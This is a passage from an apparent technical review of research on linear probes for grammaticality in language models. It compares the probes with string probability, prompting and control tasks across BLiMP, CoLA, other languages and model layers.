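|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.61 → 0.73–0.74 | 0.79 → 0.84 | 0.67–0.69 → 0.78–0.80 | 0.50–0.55 → 0.66–0.70 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.60–0.61 → 0.76 | 0.78 → 0.84–0.85 | 0.68–0.70 → 0.81–0.82 | 0.51–0.55 → 0.61–0.66 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.58 → 0.77 | 0.75 → 0.86–0.87 | 0.62–0.65 → 0.79–0.81 | 0.49–0.54 → 0.59–0.64 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.58 → 0.79 | 0.75 → 0.88 | 0.62–0.65 → 0.79–0.81 | 0.49–0.54 → 0.67–0.71 |
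| OLMo-2-7B | 0.61 → 0.75–0.76 | 0.77–0.78 → 0.85 | 0.67–0.69 → 0.78–0.80 | 0.51–0.55 → 0.60–0.65 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.61–0.62 → 0.71–0.72 | 0.79–0.80 → 0.80–0.81 | 0.68–0.70 → 0.74–0.76 | 0.52–0.56 → 0.55–0.60 |

The Llama-3.1-8B probe scores a random grammatical BLiMP sentence above a random ungrammatical one 76% of the time, compared with about 60% for string probability. Within minimal pairs the gap is much smaller, with about 84% for the probe and 78% for string probability. This fits Hu and colleagues' account that pairing removes most of what makes string probability a poor judge of grammar. On SyntaxGym, string probability is close to guessing, and the probes are not very good either.

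The probe's advantage over string probability is smallest for OLMo-3-7B, at about one percentage point in pair accuracy, and on SyntaxGym the two intervals overlap. String probability works about as well in OLMo-3-7B as in the other models, so the gap is smaller because the probe does worse. Wang and colleagues do not explain why.

The two Gemma models have identical baseline intervals in all four columns, even though their baselines differ on individual grammatical phenomena. This may be a coincidence or a copying error, so comparing the two baselines would mean little.

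### Errors that string probability catches better

Wang and colleagues also split the BLiMP results into its 12 phenomena, which gives 72 comparisons across the six models. The probe has a higher AUC than string probability in 71 of them and ties in the other. The results are less one-sided for pair accuracy, and string probability is more accurate in every model for two phenomena.

String probability does better than the probe on anaphor agreement and ellipsis. In anaphor agreement, a reflexive pronoun has to match its noun ("The cats licked themselves", not "itself"). String probability picks the right sentence in 98% or 99% of these pairs, and the probe does so in 90% to 98%. In the ellipsis pairs, the ungrammatical sentence leaves an adjective without its noun, as in "Ann bought one red chair and Ben bought two red". String probability gets 82% to 89% of these right, and the probe 71%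 to 78%. In both cases the error probably shows up as one very unlikely word or full stop, which a next-token predictor is best suited to detect.

String probability depends heavily on pairing for the same anaphor sentences. When the sentences are not compared in pairs, string probability has an AUC of only 0.65 to 0.69, while the probe's is 0.78 to 0.93.

For OLMo-3-7B, string probability has higher pair accuracy than the probe on seven of the 12 phenomena. The probe is slightly more accurate overall because of its results on the other phenomena, especially the use of words such as "ever" that normally need a negation or a question nearby. On pairs that test those words, the probe scores 88% and string probability scores 72%.

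Li and Kim found similarly uneven results with their mass-mean probes. On some BLiMP datasets the probe was more accurate than string probability in nearly all of their 25 models, and on others it was less accurate in nearly all of them. They conclude that the two methods complement each other. This consistency across models suggests that the differences come from the constructions themselves and are not just noise in individual probes.

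### From one kind of error to another

Li and Kim studied 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters, all of which beat chance on BLiMP when judged by string probability. In the first experiment, Li and Kim fitted probes on the mixed LI-Adger sentences and tested them separately on each of BLiMP's 67 datasets. They counted a probe as successful on a dataset if it beat the null probe by their 5-point margin.

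The smallest model, Pythia-14M, succeeded on 9 of the 67 datasets (13.4%), and the largest, Qwen3-14B, on 63 (94.0%). Every other model succeeded on at least 27. The number of parameters was the best predictor of success. Wang and colleagues' models show no clear trend with size, but they cover a much narrower range, from 1 to 9 billion parameters.

A probe trained on a mix of datasets may have learned one general distinction or several specific ones. To find out which, Li and Kim trained probes on one BLiMP dataset at a time and tested each on every other. They used the 40 datasets that mark the word where the error appears, which gives 1,600 combinations per model. For example, a probe trained on reflexive pronouns should fail on subject-verb agreement if it learned only about reflexive pronouns.

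In the larger models, the probes mostly succeeded on datasets they weren't trained on. When they used hidden states from the final punctuation mark, their success rate ranged from 7.81% of training and test dataset pairs in Pythia-14M to 94.38% in Llama-3.1-8B. Excluding pairs in which both datasets concern the same phenomenon lowered the success rate by only 2.2 percentage points on average.

Accuracy still depends on the kind of error. It was on average 6.64% higher when the probe was fitted and tested on the same phenomenon. Some of this could come from surface resemblance, because BLiMP's templates reuse words and sentence shapes. Li and Kim measured how similar each pair of datasets was in sentence length, vocabulary and average hidden states. All three measures helped predict accuracy, but accuracy remained well above the null after Li and Kim statistically removed these effects. So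 the probes seem to share a general component and also have a component specific to each phenomenon.

### Before, at and after the error

Li and Kim ran the same 1,600 combinations at three positions: the word before the error (the control), the word where the error appears, and the final punctuation mark. The three positions in "These dogs likes to jump." are "dogs", "likes" and the full stop.

No model showed sensitivity at the word before the error, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because Li and Kim used the probes at that position to set the margin for success.

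All 25 models showed sensitivity at the word with the error and at the end of the sentence. More combinations succeeded at the end, but the successful probes were on average more accurate at the error. Probes at the error also depended more on the phenomenon. Their accuracy was 14.0% higher when the training and test phenomena matched, about twice the advantage at the end of the sentence.

The hidden state at the wrong word may reflect a particular violation, such as a plural noun with a singular verb, while the state at the full stop may represent something closer to "this sentence contains an error". But sentences are also easier to compare at the end, because the token there is nearly always the same. Centring the vectors by token may widen the difference between the two positions, since it can remove some of the signal at words that appear only in ungrammatical sentences.

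Li and Kim take these results to mean that models keep a representation of grammaticality and update it as the sentence unfolds. The experiment supports only part of this, because it used separate probes at each position and does not show whether the direction that predicts grammaticality at "likes" also predicts it at the full stop.

### From English to other languages

Wang and colleagues tested their English-trained probes on benchmarks in six other languages without further training. They left out the OLMo models because those models have limited multilingual ability. The table shows results for the larger Llama and Gemma models, again with string probability first and the probe second.

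| Language | Measure | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish | AUC | 0.65 → 0.74 | 0.66 → 0.83 |
| Dutch | AUC | 0.62 → 0.65 | 0.63 → 0.73 |
| Dutch | Pair accuracy | 0.84 → 0.77 | 0.86 → 0.84 |
| Italian | AUC | 0.61 → 0.65 | 0.56 → 0.70 |
| Russian | AUC | 0.46 → 0.58 | 0.47 → 0.65 |
| Japanese | AUC | 0.59 → 0.63 | 0.59 → 0.70 |
| Chinese | AUC | 0.57 → 0.60 | 0.58 → 0.67 |
| Chinese | Pair accuracy | 0.65 → 0.69 | 0.62 → 0.75 |

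For these two models, the probe's AUC is at least as high as that of string probability in every language. For Llama-3.2-1B, the probe leads by only 0.01 or 0.02 in Dutch, Italian and Chinese, and has no lead in Japanese. Some of the larger leads are partly due to a weak baseline. In Russian, for example, string probability has an AUC below 0.5, so it ranks unacceptable sentences above acceptable ones slightly more often than the reverse.

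Dutch pair accuracy is the clear exception, with the English probe scoring 2 to 9 points below string probability in all four models. String probability works best for comparing sentences within a pair, and it doesn't depend on transfer from English. It reaches 84% on the Dutch pairs in Llama-3.1-8B. In Chinese, string probability gets only 59% to 65% of pairs right, and the English probe does better.

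Transfer was much weaker when Wang and colleagues trained probes on the other languages' benchmarks, which they did only for Llama-3.2-1B. Across the 30 pairs of different training and test languages, AUC ranged from 0.49 to 0.60 and averaged 0.53. The English probe averaged 0.60 on the same six languages.

Wang and colleagues suggest that English dominates the model's internal representations because it dominates the model's training text. That is plausible, but the probes also differed in their own training data. The English probe learned from up to 80,000 ordinary and scrambled sentences, while most of the others learned from far fewer sentences, which contained different kinds of errors. Training the English probe on CoLA alone would have made the comparison fairer.

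Li and Kim tested five of their strongest models on German, French, Russian, Hebrew and Mandarin Chinese. Probes fitted and tested within one of these languages worked in all five models. The successful probes had a mean accuracy of 61.4%, compared with 66.6% in English. When the probes were fitted on English instead, the success rate fell only slightly in the two Llama models but sharply in OLMo-7B and Qwen3-4B. Transfer between the other languages was common but depended on the model.

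These results look more favourable than those of Wang and colleagues, partly because the standard for success is low. If the scores in each class follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.57 corresponds to an accuracy of about 55% at the best threshold, just enough to count as a success. Five of the 30 weak transfers in Llama-3.2-1B reach that level. The languages do seem to share some signal, but in most models it is too weak for judging individual sentences reliably.

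### Why the mass-mean probes often trail string probability

Wang and colleagues' probes beat string probability on BLiMP pairs in all six models, but Li and Kim's often do not. On these pairs, Li and Kim's mass-mean probes range from 13.4 points less accurate than string probability to 6.89 points more accurate. They tend to do better relative to string probability in larger models (the difference in accuracy has a correlation of 0.79 with the log of the parameter count).

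Much of this disagreement may come from the choice of models. Eight of Li and Kim's 25 models have fewer than a billion parameters, and the mass-mean probe does worst on these. Wang and colleagues tested no models that small.

The probes also differ, since only the logistic probe can correct for overlapping properties such as plausibility. Wang and colleagues had up to 50 times as many training sentences as Li and Kim. They also chose the best layer for each model on validation data, whereas Li and Kim always used the last layer, whose output the model converts directly into next-token probabilities. Li and Kim acknowledge that the choice of layer can make a substantial difference.

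Li and Kim's main accuracy figures are lower still because they depend on a fixed threshold, and both sentences in a correctly ranked pair can fall on the same side of it. The threshold cannot explain why the probe ranks pairs less accurately than string probability does, because ranking a pair only requires comparing its two scores.

Neither study varied these factors separately, so it is unclear how much each contributes. Fitting both kinds of probe to the same sentences at the same layer would resolve much of this uncertainty.

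### Is there a stronger probability baseline?

Wang and colleagues' baseline is log probability divided by length. This looks like a good choice for unpaired sentences, because length-normalised log probability and a version that also corrects for word frequency gave the best AUCs of the five scores that Hu and colleagues tried. But total log probability seems to be better for minimal pairs.

In *How to Make the Most of LLMs’ Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments*, Ide, Nishida and colleagues (2025) compared nine ways of getting judgments from large models. On BLiMP, dividing scores by length lowered pair accuracy by 2.3 to 2.9 points in all six models they tested. For example, Llama-3-70B fell from 79.6% to 77.1%.

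Ide and colleagues also improved on the total by putting a line such as "The following sentence is grammatically acceptable" in front of each sentence and computing the probability of the whole text. This raised Llama-3-70B to 84.4%. The opening line is the same for both sentences in a pair, so any improvement must come from its effect on the words that follow. Under Hu and colleagues' model, the line presumably makes errors less likely, which widens the probability gap between the grammatical sentence and the ungrammatical one.

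This in-template score beat length-normalised probability by 4.4 to 7.3 points in the three base models. A gain of that size would remove most or all of the probe's lead on BLiMP pairs in Wang and colleagues' Llama and OLMo models, though probably not in the Gemma models, where the lead exceeds 10 points. But Ide and colleagues tested much larger models, and a model with 1 billion parameters may make less use of the opening line. Nobody has compared the two methods on the same model.

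The probe's lead looks more likely to hold on unpaired sentences. Ide and colleagues tested only pairs, and the opening line does not help make two unrelated messages equally probable. None of Hu and colleagues' scores had an AUC above 0.75 in either of their two models, while five of the six probes exceed 0.75 on CoLA.

There is still room for a better baseline here. Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues (2024), in *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?*, proposed the score

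(*p* − β*u* + γ) / ℓ

where *p* is the sentence's log probability, *u* is the log probability it would have if each word occurred independently at its usual frequency, and ℓ is its length. The older frequency-corrected score is the special case β = 1 and γ = 0. Tjuatja and colleagues instead estimated β and γ for each model from human ratings of 1,450 sentences. On held-out sentences, this raised the correlation with human ratings by up to 0.17 over the older score and by up to 0.33 over plain log probability. The best γ was always positive, which means that simply dividing by length favours long sentences too much.

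The comparison favours the probe, which learns from tens of thousands of labelled sentences, while string probability uses none. A fairer comparison would estimate β and γ on the same scrambled sentences that the probe uses. String probability would probably still do worse on unpaired sentences, because it has only two adjustable numbers, but by less than the published figures suggest.

### Asking the model directly

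The most obvious alternative to a probe is to ask the model whether a sentence is grammatical. Wang and colleagues gave their base models a few worked examples and then a new sentence, and checked whether "Yes" or "No" was the more probable answer. The probes were more accurate than this method for every model on every dataset. When prompted this way, the two smallest models were close to chance on BLiMP.

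But base models of this size are poorly suited to such a test because they haven't been trained to follow instructions. Ide and colleagues asked larger models about each sentence in a pair separately and chose the one for which the model gave "Yes" a higher probability. The base version of Llama-3-70B got 73.6% of BLiMP pairs right, and the instruction-trained version got 88.9%. Qwen2, a base model with 57 billion parameters, reached 89.0%, slightly above the 88.6% for a majority vote of human judges. The probe on Gemma-2-9B, a far smaller model, gets 88%, so the best probes and the best prompts in these two studies are about equally accurate on pairs.

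Model size has a fairly consistent effect on which method is more accurate. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models on 1,048 sentence pairs. String probability was more accurate in models with fewer than 70 billion parameters, and prompting was more accurate in larger ones. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, found a similar pattern for a question of meaning, which word in a sentence should carry the emphasis. Asking the model to choose between two sentences was more accurate than string probability in some models with as few as 12 billion parameters.

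Two methods can both be highly accurate without drawing on the same knowledge. Song and colleagues found that answers from prompts and from string probability agreed only weakly, with a kappa of about 0.25 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). A model's prompted answers also matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a very similar model. Wang and colleagues report only overall accuracy for prompting, so it is unknown whether probes and prompts fail on the same sentences.

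Current commercial models do better still. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, asked Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna to choose the better sentence in 348 BLiMP pairs. The models agreed with the majority of human judges on 93.7% to 95.3% of the pairs, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. Agreement fell to between 81.2% and 90.1% when the models rated each sentence separately on a scale from 1 to 5.

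Prompting one of these models is therefore the better way to find out whether a sentence is grammatical. Probes are useful for testing whether a model that cannot follow instructions has still learned to distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

Tang and Qu also found that for 19 of the 348 pairs (5.5%), no more than half of the judges preferred the sentence labeled grammatical in BLiMP. Pair accuracy measures agreement with those labels, so a one-point lead like the one for OLMo-3-7B is very weak evidence of which method is closer to English speakers' judgments.

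## Is the probe reading grammar or something correlated with it?

Grammatical sentences tend to be more probable than ungrammatical ones, and in many datasets they also contain different words or make better sense. A probe could use any of these differences to separate the two classes without detecting grammar. Wang et al. and Li and Kim tested several such explanations, and their results rule out some more firmly than others.

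### String probability

If a probe merely recovered the model's own string probability, its scores would rank sentences in the same order as that probability. Wang and colleagues checked this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two scores order the sentences identically and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The table's middle column gives the range of correlations across their six models, and the last column gives a point of comparison, explained below.

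| Benchmark | Probe score and string probability | Perfect grammar detector and string probability |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | 0.23–0.31 | 0.14–0.20 |
| CoLA | 0.34–0.47 | 0.21–0.30 |
| SyntaxGym | 0.09–0.30 | 0.03–0.07 |

Wang and colleagues correctly conclude that the probe scores are not just string probability in another form, but a weak correlation between the two does not show that the probe is independent of probability. String probability also depends on how common the message is, and Hu and colleagues point out that this can outweigh the effect of grammar. A probe's score could therefore come entirely from one component of string probability and still correlate only weakly with the total.

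Suppose that half the sentences contain an error, that an error lowers the log probability by 5, and that the log probabilities of the messages have a standard deviation of 8 (all invented figures). The error term then has a standard deviation of 2.5. A probe that measured only this term would have a correlation with the total of

2.5 / √(8² + 2.5²) ≈ 0.30

It is more useful to compare the observed correlations with those of a perfect grammar detector, which gives one score to every grammatical sentence and a lower one to every ungrammatical sentence. Its rank correlation with string probability depends only on the AUC of string probability and the share *p* of grammatical sentences:

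ρ = √12 · √(*p*(1 − *p*)) · (AUC − 0.5)

With an AUC of 0.60 and equal classes, this is 0.17. The actual probes exceed the corresponding value in all 18 combinations of model and benchmark, though sometimes only slightly. So they seem to share something with string probability besides the grammaticality label. This could be plausibility or word frequency, or something harmless, such as how serious an error is.

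Wang and colleagues also retrained the probe with the average log probability of the sentence as an extra input. This did not consistently improve the probe across models or benchmarks. Either probability is of no use to the probe, or the hidden state already contains the useful part of it.

Their next experiment shows that the hidden state contains a good deal of information about probability. They trained a ridge regression, a linear predictor with a penalty on large weights, to predict average log probability from the hidden states of ordinary sentences, then tested it on the three benchmarks. The share of variance it explained (R²) was 0.51 to 0.68 using the last token's hidden state, and 0.55 to 0.73 when they used every token and predicted the running average up to that point. A linear probe could therefore draw on probability, but these experiments do not show whether it does.

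Li and Kim tested this more directly by reversing the usual relation between grammaticality and probability. For each test dataset, they fitted the probe on sentences from the other BLiMP datasets and from SCaMP, another English benchmark. They drew the grammatical sentences from the least probable fifth and the ungrammatical ones from the most probable fifth. A probe that detected probability would learn the wrong rule from these sentences and fail on the test data.

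Reversing the usual relation between probability and grammaticality in the fitting sentences barely reduced accuracy. The largest average drop in any of the 25 models was 3.19 percentage points, and in one model accuracy rose by 6.12 points. Strengthening that relation, by using probable grammatical sentences and improbable ungrammatical ones, changed accuracy by between −2.61 and +1.53 points. Except in the smallest models, nearly every probe that succeeded with ordinary fitting sentences also succeeded with the reversed ones.

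This experiment is much stronger evidence than the correlations. A mass-mean direction includes every average difference between the classes, so the reversed sentences should have added a probability component that points the wrong way. That component must be small compared with the one for grammaticality. But the experiment reversed only the probability of whole sentences. An improbable word can still mark an error in a highly probable sentence, so the probe could still be responding to local surprise.

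### Plausibility

Wang and colleagues applied their probes to three datasets (2,430 sentences in total) of paired grammatical sentences that differ only in plausibility, such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle". String probability picked the plausible sentence substantially more often than the probe did, the reverse of the usual result. This shows that the probe is less sensitive to plausibility than string probability is, but not that it ignores plausibility. A probe that ignored plausibility would pick the plausible sentence only half the time.

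Li and Kim tested whether implausibility affects how well probes detect ungrammatical sentences. SCaMP has a plausible and an implausible version of each dataset. In the implausible version, every sentence combines a verb with the wrong kind of noun, as in "The house eats the sandwich", and some sentences are also ungrammatical. They trained probes on plausible sentences and evaluated them on both versions. If the probes measured oddness in general, they would classify nearly all the implausible sentences as ungrammatical, and accuracy on those sentences would fall towards 50%.

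Accuracy averaged 1.06 points lower on the implausible sentences, and the difference ranged from −0.57 to 4.34 points across models. Of the probes that succeeded on a plausible dataset, 90.2% also succeeded on its implausible version. The drop is small but not negligible, because even in the strongest models the probes were right only about two-thirds of the time.

Li and Kim subtract the average full-stop vector from each full stop's vector before they apply a probe, which could hide a larger effect of implausibility on the score. If they computed this average separately for each dataset, the subtraction would cancel any shift common to all the implausible sentences, and the threshold could not reveal it. Their result would still show that the probes separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences when both are nonsense, but not that nonsense leaves the score unchanged.

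### General acceptability

Factors besides plausibility also make a sentence sound better or worse, so Li and Kim assembled 26 datasets that contrast properties other than grammaticality. Six compare degrees of possibility, from probable events to inconceivable ones. Nine divide sentences by human ratings, such as how easy they are to picture or how emotionally arousing they are. The other 11 contrast true and false statements.

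Probes fitted on BLiMP succeeded on these datasets in 11.2% of cases, and probes fitted on these datasets succeeded on BLiMP in 11.5%. Probes fitted on one BLiMP dataset succeeded on another in 55.9% of cases. Most of the overlap between BLiMP and these datasets came from a few datasets. The overlap is far too small for grammaticality to be the same as general acceptability, but it suggests that the two share part of their direction.

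To see how much the probes depend on this shared part, Li and Kim removed it. Let θ be the direction of a grammaticality probe, and let φ be the difference between the class means of another dataset, for example the mean plausible sentence minus the mean implausible one. The part of θ that lies along φ is called its projection onto φ. Subtracting it gives

θ<sub>φ</sub> = θ − (θ · φ / ‖φ‖²) φ

The new direction, θ<sub>φ</sub>, is at right angles to φ, so θ<sub>φ</sub> · φ = 0. Since φ is the difference between the class means of plausible and implausible sentences, the new probe gives both classes the same average score.

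The earlier example with two coordinates shows how this can help. Plausibility moved a sentence along φ = (1, 1), and an unlucky choice of four training sentences produced the mass-mean direction θ = (4, 2). The projection of θ onto φ is (3, 3), and subtracting it from θ leaves (1, −1), the direction that classifies all six sentences correctly.

Li and Kim tried three choices of φ:

- the average of the difference vectors from all 26 datasets
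- the single difference vector, among those 26, most similar in direction to θ
- as a control, the average of 26 difference vectors from other grammaticality datasets

The first two subtractions left success rates and accuracy almost unchanged, except in some of the smaller models. The control, which removed the direction that other grammaticality datasets had in common, reduced the probes to chance. This shows that subtracting one direction is enough to make a probe fail if it is the right direction. It also supports the earlier evidence that different kinds of errors share a component.

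However, each test removes only one direction, and acceptability may involve several. Averaging vectors for properties as different as truth and emotional arousal may also cancel much of what the test is meant to remove. The second choice of φ avoids the averaging but leaves the other 25 vectors in place. A stricter test would remove all 26 directions together, which would still leave more than 99% of the dimensions in a model with 4,096 coordinates. Li and Kim conclude only that their probes detect a mixture of grammaticality and acceptability in which grammaticality dominates.

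### Words and templates

A probe can also predict a benchmark's labels from vocabulary alone if the labels correlate with particular words. He, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding Probing*, trained logistic probes separately on each of BLiMP's 67 datasets. As a baseline, they used GloVe, which assigns each word one vector regardless of context. They averaged the word vectors in each sentence, which discards word order.

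On 26 of the 67 datasets, this baseline had an F1 score above 0.9. F1 balances missed cases against false alarms, and always giving the same answer here would score at most 0.67. In some pairs, particular words predict the label. For example, "No boy knew fewer than six guys" is grammatical and "No boy knew at most six guys" is not, so a probe trained on such pairs only has to learn that "at most" goes with the ungrammatical label. Agreement errors are harder to detect this way, because "disgusts" is wrong after "these casseroles" but right after "this casserole".

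The baseline's good results on ellipsis are more puzzling. In He and colleagues' example, both sentences contain the same words in a different order, so their averages should be identical. Perhaps the full stop was treated as part of the last word, in which case the two sets of words would differ.

Bhattacharya, Zouhar and Bojar (2022), in *Sentence Ambiguity, Grammaticality and Complexity Probes*, found the same problem with an even simpler baseline. They represented each sentence by its word counts, giving more weight to words that are rare in the dataset. A classifier using these counts was accurate on all but seven of 26 syntactic BLiMP tasks and nearly perfect on most of the semantic ones. They concluded that BLiMP is unsuitable for training probes because its templates leave cues in the word counts.

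Comparing a probe only with guessing can easily mislead. A probe for ambiguous sentences on one layer of BERT, an early transformer model, was 58% accurate, which is better than guessing but worse than the 66% achieved with word counts alone. He et al. also call for strong baselines, and they dropped the 26 easy datasets before analysing GPT-2 XL.

These results are a serious problem for probes trained and tested on the same BLiMP dataset, but a much smaller one for the two 2026 studies. Wang and colleagues' main probes are not trained on BLiMP, so they cannot learn that "at most" signals an error there. In Li and Kim's experiment with 40 BLiMP datasets, only 40 of the 1,600 combinations use the same dataset for fitting and testing. Their first experiment fits probes on examples from the linguistics literature, which follow no common template.

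Word cues can still carry over between datasets that use similar constructions, such as the several datasets on "ever" and similar words. But they don't explain transfer from reflexive pronouns to subject-verb agreement well, because the words that signal an error are different.

### What shuffled labels can and cannot rule out

Li and Kim's null probe, which they fit after shuffling the labels, offers little protection against such cues. Shuffling breaks the link between the labels and grammar, but also their link to word choice, length, plausibility and everything else. The null probe has no rule to learn, so its accuracy on new sentences is close to 50% whatever the real probe relies on. Beating the null probe shows that the result is not a chance fluctuation and that the hidden states contain something related to the labels, but not what that something is.

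Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a more informative comparison. They studied part-of-speech tagging, where a probe has to label each word as a noun, verb or one of 43 other categories. For the control task, they assigned every distinct word a random tag and kept it the same in all contexts. If "run" gets the adjective tag, it counts as an adjective wherever it occurs. A probe can learn this task only by identifying words and memorising their tags. They define

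selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A large value means that the probe does much better on the real task than on arbitrary labels, which it can only memorise. The table shows their results on the first layer of ELMo, a language model that predates the transformers discussed here.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
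| Network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The linear probe and the neural network probe are almost equally accurate on real parts of speech, but the network can also memorise most of an arbitrary assignment of labels to words. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore weaker evidence about what ELMo represents. The linear probe also memorises a great deal. On ELMo's second layer, it was slightly less accurate on parts of speech than on the first, at 96.6%, but its selectivity (accuracy on the real labels minus accuracy on the arbitrary ones) was higher, at 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that a word's identity is easier to recover from the first layer, and that probes there use it as a shortcut. The layer with the higher accuracy may therefore not be the one that represents parts of speech better.

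*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to selectivity because the control task it relies on looks nothing like language. A word like "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task gives it the same tag everywhere, so the best possible solution is to memorise each word's tag. High accuracy on such a task does not show that a probe could have learned real grammar by itself.

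*Probing via Prompting (2022)* reports a case where selectivity was misleading. A probe based on prompting reached 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real parts of speech. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although a different test had indicated the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that accuracy on random labels measures only the probe's own ability to learn. That assumption looks doubtful, because the random tag depends on the word, and a hidden state usually contains a lot of information about which word it belongs to.

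A control task is most useful when it isolates one shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers (2026)* gives an example from outside grammar. Its probes predict which hidden states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will help when inserted into the model's computation. States from earlier positions in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could score well using position alone.

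One of the paper's controls gives all states at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only by recognising positions. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate but removes any further information about individual states. All 50 probes at the layers reported in the main text had a higher AUC than the shuffled-label control, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other.

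The same idea would work for grammaticality, with labels shuffled only among sentences that contain the same critical word. In the example above, every sentence with "at most" is ungrammatical, so shuffling would change nothing and the control probe would do as well as the real one, which would expose the word cue. Sentences with "disgusts" carry both labels, so shuffling their labels would remove the information about agreement while keeping the words. A probe that beat this control would have to use more than the critical word.

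### Surprise and disorder

Another possibility is that the probe learned from Wang and colleagues' training data to detect surprise or disorder in general. A random word, as in "They had to Krenz do it", is unexpected as well as ungrammatical, and shuffled words are out of order.

Transfer to BLiMP rules out the simplest corruption cues as an explanation, because a detector of rare words or scrambled order would find few of them there. Transfer also works in the other direction. Probes that Wang and colleagues trained on BLiMP separated ordinary sentences from corrupted ones with an AUC of 0.97 or 0.98. Corruption cues cannot explain Li and Kim's results, because they trained their probes on linguistic examples and benchmarks.

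Surprise is harder to dismiss, since an agreement error is also unexpected. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *How is BERT surprised?*, built a detector that uses no ungrammatical sentences and no grammaticality labels. They collected the hidden states of every token in 1,000 ordinary English sentences and fitted a multivariate normal distribution to them. The surprise of a new token is

*G* = −log *p*(*h*)

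where *p* is the density of the fitted distribution. *G* grows with the distance of *h* from the centre, after allowing for how the coordinates normally vary together. Adding up *G* over all the tokens gives a score for the sentence.

With RoBERTa, a model closely related to BERT, this detector chose the right sentence in 83.0% of BLiMP pairs, about as often as Wang and colleagues' weaker probes. The researchers also tested three types of anomaly. The table gives pair accuracy on one dataset of each type.

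| Type | Example | RoBERTa | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong inflection | These casseroles disgust/disgusts Kayla. | 97.1% | 95.3% |
| Wrong kind of noun for the verb | The plane … landed/laughed on the runway. | 90.6% | 52.8% |
| Unlikely event | Prosecutors accuse defendants/sheriffs … | 48.5% | 47.0% |

In the third category, RoBERTa's hidden states gave better-than-chance results on only one of four datasets, and BERT's on none. But when the researchers used the models' word predictions instead, both models gave "defendants" a higher probability than "sheriffs" over 90% of the time.

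Wang and colleagues found the same pattern with their probes, which did well on BLiMP but worse than word probabilities on plausibility. A detector of unusual hidden states produces this pattern without learning what counts as ungrammatical, so the pattern alone does not show that a model has a separate representation of grammaticality. Grammatical errors may simply disturb the hidden states more than unlikely events do.

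The linear probes add evidence because they work only if errors move the hidden state in a fairly consistent direction, whereas the detector can respond to a shift in any direction. An agreement error and a missing word must therefore have some effect in common, but that effect could be a general signal that something unexpected has occurred.

Some results for individual phenomena count against the idea that the probe only measures how surprising the words are. If it simply measured the most surprising word, it should do particularly well on ellipsis and reflexive pronouns, but these are the two phenomena on which string probability beats it in every model. On words like "ever", the probe gets 80% to 91% of pairs correct, compared with 67% to 72% for string probability. A measure of total surprise could not produce that advantage, although a more complicated combination of surprises might.

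Li and Kim's implausible sentences are a better test than Wang and colleagues' plausibility pairs, because they contain the second type of anomaly in the table, which clearly affects RoBERTa's hidden states. Li and Kim's probes still separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences almost as well as before. But the models are different, and the question about centring applies here too.

One could test whether the probes trained on corrupted text respond to surprising words rather than to grammar by placing the same random words where the grammar allows them. "They had to see Krenz" contains the same unexpected name as "They had to Krenz do it", but only the second sentence is ungrammatical. A probe that gave both sentences low scores would be responding to the name.

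## How does probe performance change from layer to layer?

A language model has a hidden state after every layer, so researchers can train a separate probe on each layer's state. The curve of probe performance against layer is the model's layer profile. Most published profiles for grammaticality rise through the early layers and then level off, and many fall a little towards the end. The curve's height and the position of its peak vary widely across models and tasks.

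### The best layers in six recent models

Wang and colleagues trained logistic probes at every layer of their six models and found that probes at the middle layers generally did best. For each model, the table gives the layer whose probe had the highest AUC on their validation set of ordinary and scrambled sentences. Relative depth is the layer's number divided by the number of layers in the model.

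| Model | Layers | Best layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | 8 | 0.31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 11 | 0.34 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 18 | 0.43 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32 | 14 | 0.44 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 32 | 15 | 0.47 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 10 | 0.63 |

All six peaks lie between 0.31 and 0.63, but there is no obvious rule for where in that range a model will fall. The two Llama models peak at almost the same layer number, 10 and 11, although one has twice as many layers as the other. The Gemma models peak at layers 8 and 18, so the Llama result probably doesn't mean that every model needs about ten layers to work out whether a sentence is grammatical.

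The curves are probably high and fairly flat around these peaks. Wang and colleagues plot them without listing the values, so this estimate relies on some of their other results. Their probes trained on BLiMP used the same selected layers and had an AUC of 0.97 or 0.98 on the scrambled text. Probes trained on scrambled sentences should do at least as well on that task, so their peak should be close to 1, which leaves little room for the surrounding layers to differ.

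Wang and colleagues compared the sparse probes, which use at most 0.5% of the coordinates from all layers combined, with probes trained on equally many coordinates chosen at random, averaging the random results over 30 draws. The random coordinates still gave useful results on BLiMP, though the selected ones did better, especially when very few were used. Wang and colleagues conclude that the signal is spread across most layers, which they say agrees with the layer profiles. The random draws alone would not establish this, because a random 0.5% in Llama-3.1-8B contains about 20 coordinates from each layer, and a few good layers could account for most of the performance.

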